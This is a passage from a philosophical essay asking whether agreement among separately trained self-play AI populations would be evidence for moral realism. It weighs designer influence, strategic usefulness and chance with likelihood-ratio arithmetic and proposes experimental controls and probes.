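1. Populations that differ greatly from us and from one another could reach the same moral view.
2. They would be more likely to do so if some moral claims are objectively true than if none are.
3. An observation that is more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false is evidence for that hypothesis.
4. So their agreement would be evidence for moral realism, and also for the particular view they agreed on.

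The third premise is a standard principle of probability, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Hasan anticipates the objection that the minds might agree only because they share a bias, which could come from human data, a common biology, or the survival benefits that cooperation offers almost anyone. Hasan replies that agreement should still raise our confidence somewhat, because there is some chance that it doesn't come from shared bias. I think this is right if moral truth can affect what the agents come to believe, but it doesn't show whether the increase would be large or negligible.

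Hasan also posted the essay on an online forum, where one reader objected that anyone who can design minds can make them believe any ethical framework. Hasan replied that designers who can force a view on a mind can also choose not to. He suggested that researchers could limit human influence by enlarging the capacities of existing minds, or by simulating millions of generations and leaving the rest to evolution.

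The reader doubted that any set-up could avoid building in the answer. Improved versions of existing minds would start from the moral intuitions those minds already had. And if natural selection acted on highly intelligent minds, they would all come to believe that they ought to have as many descendants as possible, whether or not it was true, because minds with that belief would outbreed the rest.

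On the first point, Hasan answered that intuitions, and our confidence in them, might change as minds became more capable. That confidence often decides which of two conflicting intuitions we keep. Hasan agreed with the second point. Another reply was that humans also evolved, yet few of us think that morality consists in having as many children as possible. The reader answered that people have known about evolution for only two centuries, so selection has had little time to favour those who deliberately pursue descendants. Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) also predicts that selection will favour such people in the very long run.

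The prediction about descendants may well be wrong, but the example still damages the argument. In it, every population agrees without anyone having chosen the answer, yet their agreement is no evidence of what is right.

### Four explanations of the same agreement

If many populations reached a norm of returning favours, there would be at least four ways to explain it.

| Explanation | Does it need human influence? | Would many separate populations agree? | Does the norm depend on moral truth? |
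|---|---|---|---|
| **Designers' values** | Yes | Yes, if they share a design | No, except through the designers |
| **Strategic usefulness** | No | Yes, in similar conditions | No, unless being useful is what makes a norm right |
| **Arbitrary settling** | No | Rarely | No |
| **Moral discovery** | No | Yes | Yes |

The designers' values can enter through the reward, the rules, the choice of game and the interpretation of results. If all the populations come from one team, or from several teams with similar ideas, those values are a hidden common cause of any agreement.

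Arbitrary settling happens when a group needs a rule and several would do equally well, as with driving on the left or the right. Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, argue that moral norms sometimes work like this, coordinating people without matching any independent fact about the world. Arbitrary settling easily explains why one population has a particular rule, but not why many populations have the same one. If five populations each choose at random among five equally good rules, the chance that they all choose a given rule is 1 in 3,125.

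Usefulness is a more serious rival to moral discovery as an explanation of agreement. The philosopher Sharon Street compared the two in 2006 as explanations of human moral judgements. Most people think that being helped by someone is a reason to help them in return. On what Street calls the *tracking account*, our ancestors came to think so because it is true, and those who could grasp such truths left more descendants. On the *adaptive link account*, the judgement spread because it connected a situation to a useful response. Street compares it to the reflex that pulls your hand away from a hot surface. The reflex protects you without representing any truth about what you ought to do.

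Street argues that the adaptive link account is simpler, because it needs no independent moral truths. She also finds it clearer and more informative about why we make the judgements we do. For instance, it easily explains obligations to one's own children by their effect on reproduction.

A similar explanation is even easier to defend for self-play agents, because researchers can inspect the whole process. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained came to cooperate because cooperation earned more reward when their partners adapted. Rewards and learning rules can explain each step, and adding that cooperation is morally right would not improve the explanation. The agents would have learned the same thing if cooperation had been morally indifferent.

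Even if we could remove all influence of the designers' values from a simulation, agents would still learn norms that benefited them, and separate populations in similar conditions would often learn the same ones. So a realist who wants to use this agreement as evidence of moral truth has to show that neither the designers' influence nor the norms' usefulness explains it.

### The arithmetic of agreement

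We can roughly estimate how much agreement would prove by using three probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that a population reaches the norm if the norm tracks moral truth, meaning that populations tend to reach it because it is right. Let *q* be the chance that a population reaches the norm if it does not track moral truth. Let *c* be the chance that a design shared by all the populations makes them all reach the norm, whether or not it tracks moral truth.

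If *k* populations all reach the norm, the strength of the evidence is given by the *likelihood ratio*:

(*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ᵏ) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ᵏ)

The numerator is the probability that all *k* populations agree if the norm tracks the truth. They can agree because the design forces them to, or, if it doesn't, because each population reaches the norm separately. The denominator is the probability that they all agree if the norm does not track the truth. We multiply our earlier odds that the norm tracks the truth by this ratio, so a ratio of 10 makes the odds ten times higher and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

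The table uses 0.6 for *p* and 0.2 for *q*.

| Populations that agree | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| **2** | 9 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| **3** | 27 | 12.5 | 2.7 |
| **5** | 243 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| **10** | 59,049 | 1.6 | 1.05 |

Someone might start by giving the norm a 10% chance of tracking moral truth. If forcing were impossible, agreement among five populations would raise that estimate to 96%. With a 1% chance of forcing, it would rise to only 48%, and with a 10% chance, to 16%.

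The ratio can never exceed 1/*c*, because the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least *c*. A 1% chance of forcing therefore limits the ratio to 100, however many populations agree. With these values of *p* and *q*, the ratio stays well below that limit, and each agreeing population after the third weakens the evidence. Even if the norm does track the truth, ten unforced populations will all reach it only about 0.6% of the time. Forcing has a 1% chance, so it is the more likely explanation if all ten agree.

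Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. In their model, a witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. At a biased line-up, witnesses pick out the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If one line-up in a hundred is biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. They connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict.

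Some disagreement can therefore make the evidence much stronger. If eight populations out of ten reach the norm, a design that forces it on all of them can't be the cause. The likelihood ratio is then 3⁸ × 0.5², or about 1,640, compared with 1.6 for ten out of ten when *c* is 0.01. This exaggerates the benefit, since a real design might strongly favor the norm without producing it in every population. If the design gave each population a 90% chance of reaching the norm, eight out of ten would give a ratio of about 60, which is still much stronger evidence than unanimity.

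### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula assumes the populations are independent once we know whether the norm tracks the truth and whether the design forces the norm. It also assumes that somebody named the norm in advance, instead of searching the results for one the populations share.

We have also assumed that a shared design is equally likely to force the norm whether or not the norm is right. That might be false if the designers are good judges of ethics. If a shared design had an 8% chance of forcing the norm when it was right and a 2% chance when it was wrong, the likelihood ratio would approach 4 as the number of agreeing populations grew. The agreement would then be evidence for the norm, but that evidence would come from the designers' judgement, which we could have learned by asking them directly.

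The values of *p* and *q* matter most, and nobody has measured either. I chose 0.6 and 0.2 to show how the formula behaves. To estimate *p* properly, we would have to know how often populations discover moral truths, and for that we would need to know some moral truths and how the agents' learning responds to them.

Strategic usefulness makes *q* high, because populations will often reach a useful norm whether or not it tracks the truth. If *q* is 0.55 and *p* is 0.6, five agreeing populations give a ratio of only 1.5, even with no chance of forcing. If moral truth makes no difference to what the agents learn, *p* equals *q* and the ratio is exactly 1, regardless of how many populations agree or whether the designers' influence is removed.

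Hasan's second premise amounts to the claim that *p* is greater than *q*. If it is, the ratio is above 1 and the essay's modest conclusion follows. But whether *p* is greater than *q* depends on what morality is, which is the question the argument was supposed to help answer.

### If morality is a kind of agreement

*Contractarians* hold that morality consists of rules it is rational for people to accept for their mutual benefit. Two of them, David Gauthier in *Morals by Agreement* and Peter Danielson in *Artificial Morality*, see moral behaviour as a strategic response to situations like the prisoner's dilemma. A *constrained maximizer* gives up the gains from cheating when it expects others to do the same. With the payoffs in our table, two constrained maximizers who recognise each other earn 2 a round, while two ordinary maximizers earn nothing.

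On this view, a norm's usefulness to those who follow it is a large part of what makes it a moral norm. Agreement between self-play populations could then bear directly on ethics, even if they agreed on a norm because it was useful, much as AlphaZero's choice of openings bears on chess. However, if a population learned to ignore beings with nothing to offer or withhold, a contractarian might have to accept this as a finding about morality, while most other people would see it as a reason to reject contractarianism.

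The economist Ken Binmore (2006) goes further in treating morality as a natural phenomenon, a view he acknowledges is unpopular. He thinks fairness norms evolved to help our ancestors choose among the countless equilibria that the folk theorem describes in repeated games. Self-play populations might show which norms can help agents make that choice.

According to *Review of Natural Justice by Ken Binmore* (2024), Binmore regards justice as the fulfilment of whatever social contract prevails. If so, a norm that prevailed in a hundred simulated populations would be just in those populations, but that wouldn't show whether it is just in ours. Hédoin, in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism*, argues that Binmore's theory is vulnerable to the moral sceptic. One reply to the sceptic is that moral norms are conventions, but Hédoin concludes that this leaves a purely behaviourist view on which there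 is nothing special about morality or fairness. On such a view, agreement between populations easily counts as evidence about morality, because morality is little more than patterns of behaviour.

Other constructivists would count the agents' agreement only if it arose under suitable conditions, such as equal bargaining power or full information. Constructivists who disagree about which conditions are suitable would also disagree about which populations to count. The designers would have to choose which conditions to build into the simulation, so their values about what makes a starting point fair would affect the result, even if they had no idea which rule the agents would choose.

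### If moral facts are facts about cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser defend a form of realism in which usefulness is also central. They argue that moral facts are facts about the social conditions and practices that support cooperation. These facts don't depend on anyone's opinion, since a group can be mistaken about which of its customs keep the peace. Moral thinking evolved partly to track them, because people who understood what makes cooperation work were more likely to find partners and share in the gains.

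On this account, if populations keep adopting a norm because it supports stable cooperation, they may be tracking the kind of fact that makes moral claims true. Explaining their agreement by the norm's usefulness would then also explain it by the norm's truth. Artiga (2015) also defends a tracking relation against Street in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, arguing that the three main objections to it fail.

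I think this is the most promising realist reading of self-play, but it doesn't let us assume that the agents' norms would suit us. Sterelny and Fraser say that moral facts depend on what we are like and how we can live together, and that the best norms vary with a group's size, diversity and way of life. Agents that never age, get ill or raise children need different things from a society than we do. Their agreement might be good evidence about how agents like them can cooperate, but weaker evidence about how we should.

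Sterelny and Fraser also believe that human moral thinking tracks facts about cooperation only imperfectly and has other functions, such as marking who belongs to a group. So even on their account, a norm might spread widely among populations because it served one of these other functions.

### If moral truth is independent of nature

Non-naturalist realists believe that moral truths are not facts about cooperation, welfare or anything else that science studies. They can't say that a norm's usefulness makes it right, so they need another link between moral truth and what the agents learn.

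If there is no link, Street says, the situation is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. Street argues that reflection does not solve this, because people can only test some of their value judgements against others, so if the whole stock is unreliable, the tests will be too. Hasan's proposal to scale up the abilities of existing minds would face the same difficulty, since greater intelligence might make their views more consistent without bringing them closer to the truth.

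Moral realists can draw a more hopeful comparison with mathematics. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, points out that humans, AIs and extraterrestrials would all reach the same result if they proved a theorem correctly. If moral truths are real in the same way, she sees "a decent chance" that AIs and humans will come to share moral values. She is not certain, because it is still an open question how humans or AIs would discover such truths.

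The comparison with mathematicians works best for agents that reason, because mathematicians reach the truth through proofs that others can check. Agents that return favours because it increases their reward have done nothing comparable. Hasan's critic on the forum similarly suggested that, with artificial philosophers, the important evidence would be the content of their arguments rather than their agreement. A sound argument from one agent could be stronger evidence than unexplained agreement among many populations.

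Hasan replied to an earlier version of this point that we can learn from a reliable source without hearing its reasons, as people do when they trust scientists about vaccines. But scientists have a track record, as Hasan acknowledged, and moral reasoners do not. One proposal is to find methods of reasoning that succeed where answers can be checked and then apply them to philosophy. A reader commenting on a Forethought essay about this idea objected that checkable and uncheckable subjects may need different methods, so we would also have to ask whether the AIs' methods are plausible in themselves.

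A realist also has to accept that complete agreement can be mistaken. Sterelny and Fraser mention that realism about a subject has traditionally been expressed as the claim that everyone could always be wrong about it. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* concedes that we might all be wrong even in believing that pleasure is good and suffering is bad. The essay calls this belief self-evident and almost universally accepted, but acknowledges that nobody can explain why it is true.

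### If there are no moral truths

*Anti-realists* deny that any moral claims are true independently of what people think or feel, but they can still expect a good deal of agreement. A society that cares only about building towers and one that cares only about digging canals would both do better with rules against stealing tools and breaking contracts. They could adopt almost identical rules while disagreeing completely about what is worth doing.

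Sekatskaya similarly explains how AIs might come to share some human norms without assuming moral realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both have to move through water, and social agents might likewise develop similar norms because they all need to cooperate. She suggests that any social species is likely to have a rule against killing members of its own group. Her main concern is whether AIs will share our values, and for that purpose either moral discovery or convergent evolution would do. For someone looking for evidence of moral truth, however, the two are competing explanations, because convergent evolution predicts the agreement even if there are no moral truths to discover.

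Realists and anti-realists should therefore both expect many populations to forbid killing within the group, so observing this would do little to settle their dispute. Agreement on a norm with no strategic use would be more informative. If many separate populations gave up reward to protect beings that could neither help nor harm them, usefulness could not easily explain the protection, and chance could not easily explain why they all adopted the same norm. The designers' choices or a side effect of the learning process might still explain it, but an anti-realist would have a surprising result to account for.

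### Whether designers' influence spoils the evidence

People who think the concern about designers is exaggerated can point out that scientists design every experiment without choosing the results. Simulations of social behaviour do sometimes contradict expectations. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) simulated robots controlled by neural networks. Game theory predicts that reciprocity should be common in nature, but it did not evolve in their experiments. They found that it can evolve when it requires very few mutations, as game-theoretic models usually assume, but not when it requires many.

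This is a good answer to anyone who says that designers get out what they put in, but designers can determine a result without choosing it. The structure of André and Nolfi's robots and the way mutations worked made reciprocity fail, whether or not they wanted it to. In the formula, *c* is the chance that the shared design forces the norm, regardless of whether anyone intended this or noticed it.

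André and Nolfi's result applies to nature only if animals face a similar constraint. They argue that animals probably do, and biologists can investigate this by studying animals. To treat self-play as a moral experiment, we would need a similar reason to think that whatever shapes the agents' norms also bears on what is right.

Another reply is that influence comes in degrees, so a witness can be useful without being perfectly independent. The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a design nudges each population separately, so that three eighths of the populations that would have missed the norm now adopt it. With our original figures, *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and *q* from 0.2 to 0.5. Five agreeing populations then give a ratio of 7.6 instead of 243, but ten give about 58, and the ratio keeps growing as more populations agree.

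So if a mild influence acts separately on each population, evidence still accumulates, but more slowly. A small chance that the design forces them all to agree is much worse, because it limits what agreement can show. The reply therefore works better against some kinds of influence than others. A slightly generous reward that shifts a few populations might do little harm, but one unnoticed assumption in the software they all run on could account for all of their agreement.

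The third reply is that designers are unlikely to have caused a norm that surprises or displeases them. If a team of committed egalitarians finds that its populations all reject equal shares, wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. Such a norm should therefore lower our estimate of *c*. With five agreeing populations, reducing *c* from 1% to 0.1% raises the ratio from 8.4 to about 60.

The improvement is smaller if the designers could have caused the norm by accident. Programmers often get behaviour they neither expected nor wanted, because of a bug or a reward with unforeseen consequences. For example, the egalitarians' software might have made equal division hard to learn. Their disappointment would show that they hadn't aimed for the result, but the shared design could still have forced it.

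Agreement that surprises the designers could also arise because the behavior is useful to the agents. Suppose every population formed alliances like those in Baker's survival game, where two agents kept a third from the food. Even if the designers were appalled, we would not conclude that letting the weakest starve is right, because joining an alliance helps an agent live longer whether or not the alliance is right.

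## Experiments that could tell discovery from the designers' influence

Populations might agree on a norm because their designers' values influenced them, because the norm is strategically useful, because they settled on it arbitrarily, or because they made a moral discovery. An experiment can help distinguish these explanations by removing one possible cause and leaving the others in place. This is much easier with artificial agents than with human societies, because researchers can rerun a population's entire history with one thing changed.

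### An artificial scientist

Before he described free agents, Campolo proposed a simpler experiment to test *naturalism*, here the view that we can learn what is right or wrong by observing the physical world, much as we do in the natural and social sciences. Researchers would build a "Scientist AI" that only gathers knowledge and makes models of the world. After it had studied the world for some time, they would examine its beliefs.

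If researchers found something like "pain is bad", Campolo would count it in favour of naturalism. If they found nothing resembling a moral statement, or at most a summary of what people prefer, naturalism would lose credibility. Since either result might come from a quirk of the design, they would change the agent slightly, repeat the experiment and adjust their confidence. Campolo expects this to bring people closer to agreement unless the results are very mixed and show no clear connection to the designs.

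One reader doubted that anyone could interpret the results, because a trained network stores its beliefs as patterns of numbers and might have no single pattern for "murder", or a couple of hundred slightly different ones. Another asked why the agent's moral reasoning should lead to the truth. This reader thought that every moral theory people have reasoned their way to is disastrous if followed literally, too vague, or dependent on the intuitions of whoever holds it. A third objected that an AI could know what is moral and ignore it, as psychopaths seem to. That is a problem for Campolo's hope that such an AI would behave well, but the AI could still tell us which acts are wrong.

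A Scientist AI that studied human beings would learn that people call pain bad, because an accurate model of the world has to include that fact. To count as evidence for naturalism, the AI would have to believe that pain *is* bad, and it would be very hard to tell these two beliefs apart in a network. Giving the AI a simulated world without people would avoid the confusion, but that world may contain no pain for it to learn about. Campolo expects an agent to learn about morality by interacting with conscious beings, and a simulated berry-eater probably feels nothing.

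### Controls on the designers

Repeating a self-play experiment with different designs is a good idea, but one person's designs may all share the same assumptions. Four controls could reduce this problem.

Designers could let a program set the environments and rewards at random, including how much food there is, who meets whom, how severe punishments are, and how each agent's reward depends on what others earn. Some of the rewards should be antisocial, because rewards that range only from indifference to kindness, as in Baker's main experiments, favour cooperation from the start. Random settings prevent designers from picking, deliberately or not, the environments in which their preferred norm appears.

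Teams with opposed values could also build separate experiments, each writing its own software. One team might be egalitarians and the other people who see nothing wrong with inequality. If each design independently had a 10% chance of forcing a particular norm, both would force it only 1% of the time. An assumption that both teams took for granted could still influence both designs. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, mention a similar effort in consciousness research, an adversarial test of two leading theories that partly supported both but confirmed neither.

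Each team could preregister its predictions, naming the norm it expects and what would count as failure. Without preregistration, researchers might search the results for any of 20 norms they would like to find. If each norm has an independent one-in-ten chance of appearing everywhere for reasons unrelated to morality, they will find at least one 88% of the time.

Finally, the team could ask readers who do not know the set-up to describe recordings of the agents' behaviour, mixed with recordings of agents that move at random. If the readers see fairness in the random agents too, we should discount their other reports of fairness. These readers would still use human concepts and might guess the set-up from what they see, but they would not know who built each population, so that knowledge could not make their descriptions more generous.

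### Probes of the agents

Two further tests change the agents' situation after training. Suppose the agents have learned not to take food from one another's stores. In the first test, researchers remove every sanction for taking food and every gain from complying, so that the only consequence of taking from a store is getting food. They switch off the punishing beams, make sure that no agent withdraws cooperation from a thief, and delete any part of the reward that favoured honesty.

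If the researchers freeze the policies, the agents may keep complying out of habit. If the agents keep learning, reinforcement learning will favour whatever gets them food, and would probably gradually eliminate both habits and sincere convictions.

It would therefore be more useful to have the population also learn a pointless norm, such as avoiding blue berries, that was as hard to learn as respect for stores and whose violations were punished as often and as severely. If respect for stores lasted much longer than avoidance of blue berries, habit alone would be a poor explanation.

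An experiment by Wu and Xiao suggests another comparison. They trained pairs of agents that started with no language and communicated through seven signals, one of which was silence. In some pairs, each agent also received an echo of its own last message, which the program sometimes corrupted. These agents learned to respond when the echo did not match what they had meant to send. To test whether they were just reacting to extra input, Wu and Xiao designed a *yoked control*, in which the echo carried the agent's message from a different game, so it had the same overall statistics but no connection to the current game.

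Self-play researchers could test whether a norm depends on punishment by punishing each agent as many times as an agent in an ordinary population, but with the timing copied from another run. If the norm still appeared, it could not depend on agents being punished for breaking it.

The second test introduces a being that agents can harm but that cannot retaliate, such as a slow creature that carries food and loses health when an agent takes the food. The creature cannot offer anything in return for being left alone, no other agent will defend it, and none of the populations met one in training.

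### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what we should expect if each explanation is the main reason why populations leave others' food alone.

| Control or probe | Designers' values | Strategic usefulness | Arbitrary settling | Moral discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random environments and rewards** | Norm becomes rarer | Norm appears where it pays | Norm varies between similar runs | Norm appears even in many worlds where it does not pay |
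| **Opposed teams** | Each team's populations fit its values | Teams agree if their worlds have similar payoffs | Runs differ as much within teams as between them | Teams agree even if payoffs differ |
| **Registered predictions** | Fewer successes than before | Predictions based on payoffs succeed | Nobody can predict which norm will appear | Predictions based on a true moral theory succeed where payoffs predict otherwise |
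| **Blind readers** | Readers see the norm less often | Readers see it where it pays | Readers see different norms in different runs | Readers see it across set-ups |
| **No sanctions or gains** | Norm fades without its built-in reward | Norm fades as agents learn that it no longer pays | Norm fades like any other habit | Norm outlasts a matched pointless one |
| **Being that cannot retaliate** | Agents spare it if designers rewarded concern for others | Agents rob it | Some populations spare it | Most populations spare it and go without the food |

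In the last row's experiment, suppose opposed teams train 100 populations, rewarding agents only for their own food, and 95 populations leave the creature alone. Strategic usefulness predicts that the agents would rob it, and arbitrary settling predicts that some populations would rob it and others wouldn't. The designers' influence doesn't predict the result either, because no designer rewarded concern for others. Of the explanations in the table, only moral discovery does, but the agents might have spared the creature for a reason the table doesn't include.

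The agents might have learned that anything that moves can shoot back. Researchers could check this by making each agent rob the creature a few times without consequences, then watching what it does next. The agents might also be bad at catching moving targets, so researchers could put the same food in a basket that moves the same way. If the agents emptied the basket but left the creature alone, the result would be hard to explain by caution or clumsiness.

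If 95 populations robbed the creature, this would not show that they had failed to discover a moral truth. A contractarian might say that they owed the creature nothing. A more serious problem is that the creature is a few lines of code that presumably feels nothing, and its "health" is a number with that label. Robbing it may not be wrong, so a perceptive moral agent could reasonably take the food. The test can therefore give us reason to doubt that usefulness explains a norm, but it is much worse at showing that agents lack moral insight.

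### What researchers have already done

The closest existing approach to random environments is XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind used it to train agents. A program generates three-dimensional worlds and gives each player a goal built from a set of about 200 basic facts, such as holding a cube or seeing the opponent. A goal can offer three alternatives, each requiring three facts, which allows more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. Some games are fully cooperative and others fully competitive. In hide and seek, the seeker earns reward while it can see the hider, and the hider earns reward while it is out of sight.

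Stooke and colleagues then compared 13 versions of one agent, saved at different stages of training, by playing every version against every other in 1,000 worlds. One test was a form of Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. With more training, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself, but it tended to dominate very early versions. The researchers suggest that cooperating with a less capable partner may be harder. Of these experiments, this was the closest to the test with a helpless creature, although the early versions were weak rather than helpless. The result fits the idea that the agent cooperates when doing so is strategically useful.

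In another test, each player needed one of two equally convenient spheres, and one choice would bring it into conflict with the other player. Agents with more training avoided the conflict more often, though this did not necessarily increase their average reward. They had trained on a huge variety of other games, so their apparent restraint may be a habit that was useful there.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, tested agents in a familiar environment with unfamiliar partners, using more than 80 test scenarios. The main score is the average reward of the agents under test and excludes their partners' rewards, so a population that prospers by exploiting its partners can score well. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the effect on those partners, but only as a secondary measure.

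Melting Pot also includes scenarios that fill the world with copies of a single agent, to answer the question "what if everyone behaved like that?" An agent that eats apples and leaves the cleaning to others would do badly, so this is a sensible way to catch free-riders. But Melting Pot connects the question to human moral psychology, at least in some cultures, so a good score cannot be independent support for that way of thinking.

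More recent environments have far more possible hidden rules. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) say that XLand and similar environments do not explicitly examine how adapting to changed rules interacts with the social dilemmas those rules create, so they extended Cleanup and Harvest to do so. In their version of Cleanup, agents can combine four tools into 16 ordered pairs, and the program secretly assigns seven different cleaning effects to seven of the pairs. It can assign them in 57,657,600 ways (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10).

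That number overstates the variety, because whichever pair of tools removes the dark waste, agents must still choose between cleaning and eating. Guo and colleagues also tested language models rather than agents trained by self-play. In their version of Harvest, every team eventually used up the apples, and discovering the rules did not prevent this.

Language models can now generate the environments too. *Fig* (2026) describes a system that starts from a behaviour the researchers name and creates games in which agents can show it. This is useful for testing agents for a known problem, but a test of independence should limit human influence, and this method adds it. The designers' interests guide the game from the start, and the language model brings in what it learned from human writing.

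Researchers have generated huge numbers of environments and varied the agents' partners. Antisocial rewards have had less attention. XLand includes competitive games, and Baker mentioned trials with spiteful agents but gave no figures. None of the self-play studies described so far reports opposed design teams, registered predictions or blind readers. None compared a norm with a matched pointless one after removing all sanctions and gains, and none tested how agents treat a creature that they can harm but that cannot retaliate. Isolated examples may exist elsewhere, but these checks are not standard practice.

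### Withholding all talk of consciousness

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Edwin Turner proposed a similar test for machine consciousness. Engineers would keep the machine off the internet during its development and stop it from learning much about consciousness or neuroscience. They would then ask it about ideas that come easily to people, such as life after death or swapping bodies. For example, they might ask whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. If the machine discussed these ideas fluently without having read about them, the best explanation might be that it was drawing on its own experience.

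*Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), by the philosopher David Chalmers, discusses the chatbot LaMDA's statement that it felt happy or sad at times. The statement was weak evidence of consciousness because LaMDA had trained on a vast amount of text in which people talked about consciousness. Chalmers asks whether anyone can build a language model that describes consciousness without having trained on such text. The reason for withholding the text is the same as for withholding human moral data in self-play.

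Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) point out in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* that a machine being tested for consciousness must know enough to understand the questions but not enough to fake the answers. It should be able to discuss a film about people swapping jobs but, unless it is conscious, be baffled by one about people swapping bodies. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes a dilemma in which a model that has never encountered the relevant language presumably cannot understand the test, but exposure to that language may invalidate the result. Self-play without human text avoids this contamination but leaves the agents unable to answer any questions.

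In *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, Udell and Schwitzgebel also question whom the test would help. It is meant for people who worry that a machine could seem conscious without having the right internal workings. But those people could explain a pass by the machine's internal workings, without consciousness, while people without the worry don't need the test. Udell and Schwitzgebel welcome the attempt but think few researchers would have just the right kind of worry to justify using the test.

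Moral experiments have a similar problem. Researchers can always describe how training produced a norm. By the critics' reasoning, that description is an alternative to moral discovery only if the same training could have produced the norm without any moral truth behind it. Street would say it could have, while Sterelny and Fraser might deny this. They could therefore accept every result of the experiment and still disagree about what the agents had discovered.

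One response is to ask only whether self-play populations develop norms that resemble ours. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) reworks Schneider and Turner's test in a similar way. It replaces the question of whether consciousness is inside the machine with, in the simplest case, whether the machine talks in the ways people do when they refer to consciousness. The more modest question about norms is easier to answer, but it leaves out whether the norms are right, which is what we wanted the agents to help us with.

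### Who sets the range

Someone has to choose the range for a random draw. Suppose agents play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from our first table, and each agent's reward is its own earnings plus *w* times the other player's. The program draws each agent's *w* at random from the chosen range, with every value equally likely. Cooperating changes an agent's reward by 4*w* − 2, so the agent learns to cooperate if its *w* is above one half.

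| Range of *w* | Agents that learn to cooperate |
|---|---|
| **0 to 1** | 50% |
| **−1 to 1** | 25% |
| **−2 to 1** | 17% |

The draw is random in every row, but the person who set the range still determined how many agents would cooperate. Choosing the range at random doesn't remove this influence, because somebody must then choose which ranges to draw from. Including every possible environment doesn't remove it either. Infinitely many distinct programs could run a world, and there is no way to give them all the same chance, so somebody must decide which are more likely.

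XLand has the same limitation on a much larger scale. Its designers chose the basic facts from which the program builds goals, and these facts concern where things are and who can see or hold them. A player hit by another's tagging gadget vanishes for three seconds and returns to its starting place. None of the 10³⁷ games has a goal about pain or a broken promise. Wu and Xiao acknowledge a similar limit in their own work. They call their agents' exposure to human language minimal rather than absent, because people used human knowledge to design the environment, the network and the reward.

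We can learn something without reaching the end of this regress. In the example, agents cooperate when *w* is above one half, whatever range researchers choose. Researchers can report how behaviour depends on each setting, rather than a single overall percentage, so that people who would have chosen different ranges can all use the result.

Researchers can also measure how much the range matters by having two opposed teams each choose one. If 75% of the first team's populations leave others' food alone, compared with 70% of the second's, the choice between those ranges evidently makes little difference to this norm. Figures of 90% and 20% would show a large difference. The comparison wouldn't measure the influence of choices that both teams made in the same way. Both might assume, for example, that every agent has its own body and its own reward. Later teams could vary such assumptions once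 somebody noticed them, so I don't think the regress is vicious for questions about which norms arise under which conditions.

Deciding how much different worlds should count is a more serious problem for moral questions. Suppose populations usually respect one another's stores when the agents are equally strong, but rarely do when some are much stronger. An egalitarian might exclude the unequal worlds because their norms only reflect the power of the strong, while someone else might include them because our own world is unequal. We could learn precisely how the norm depends on strength from more runs, but not which worlds ought to count. People would have to make that moral judgement before they could treat the populations' agreement as moral evidence.
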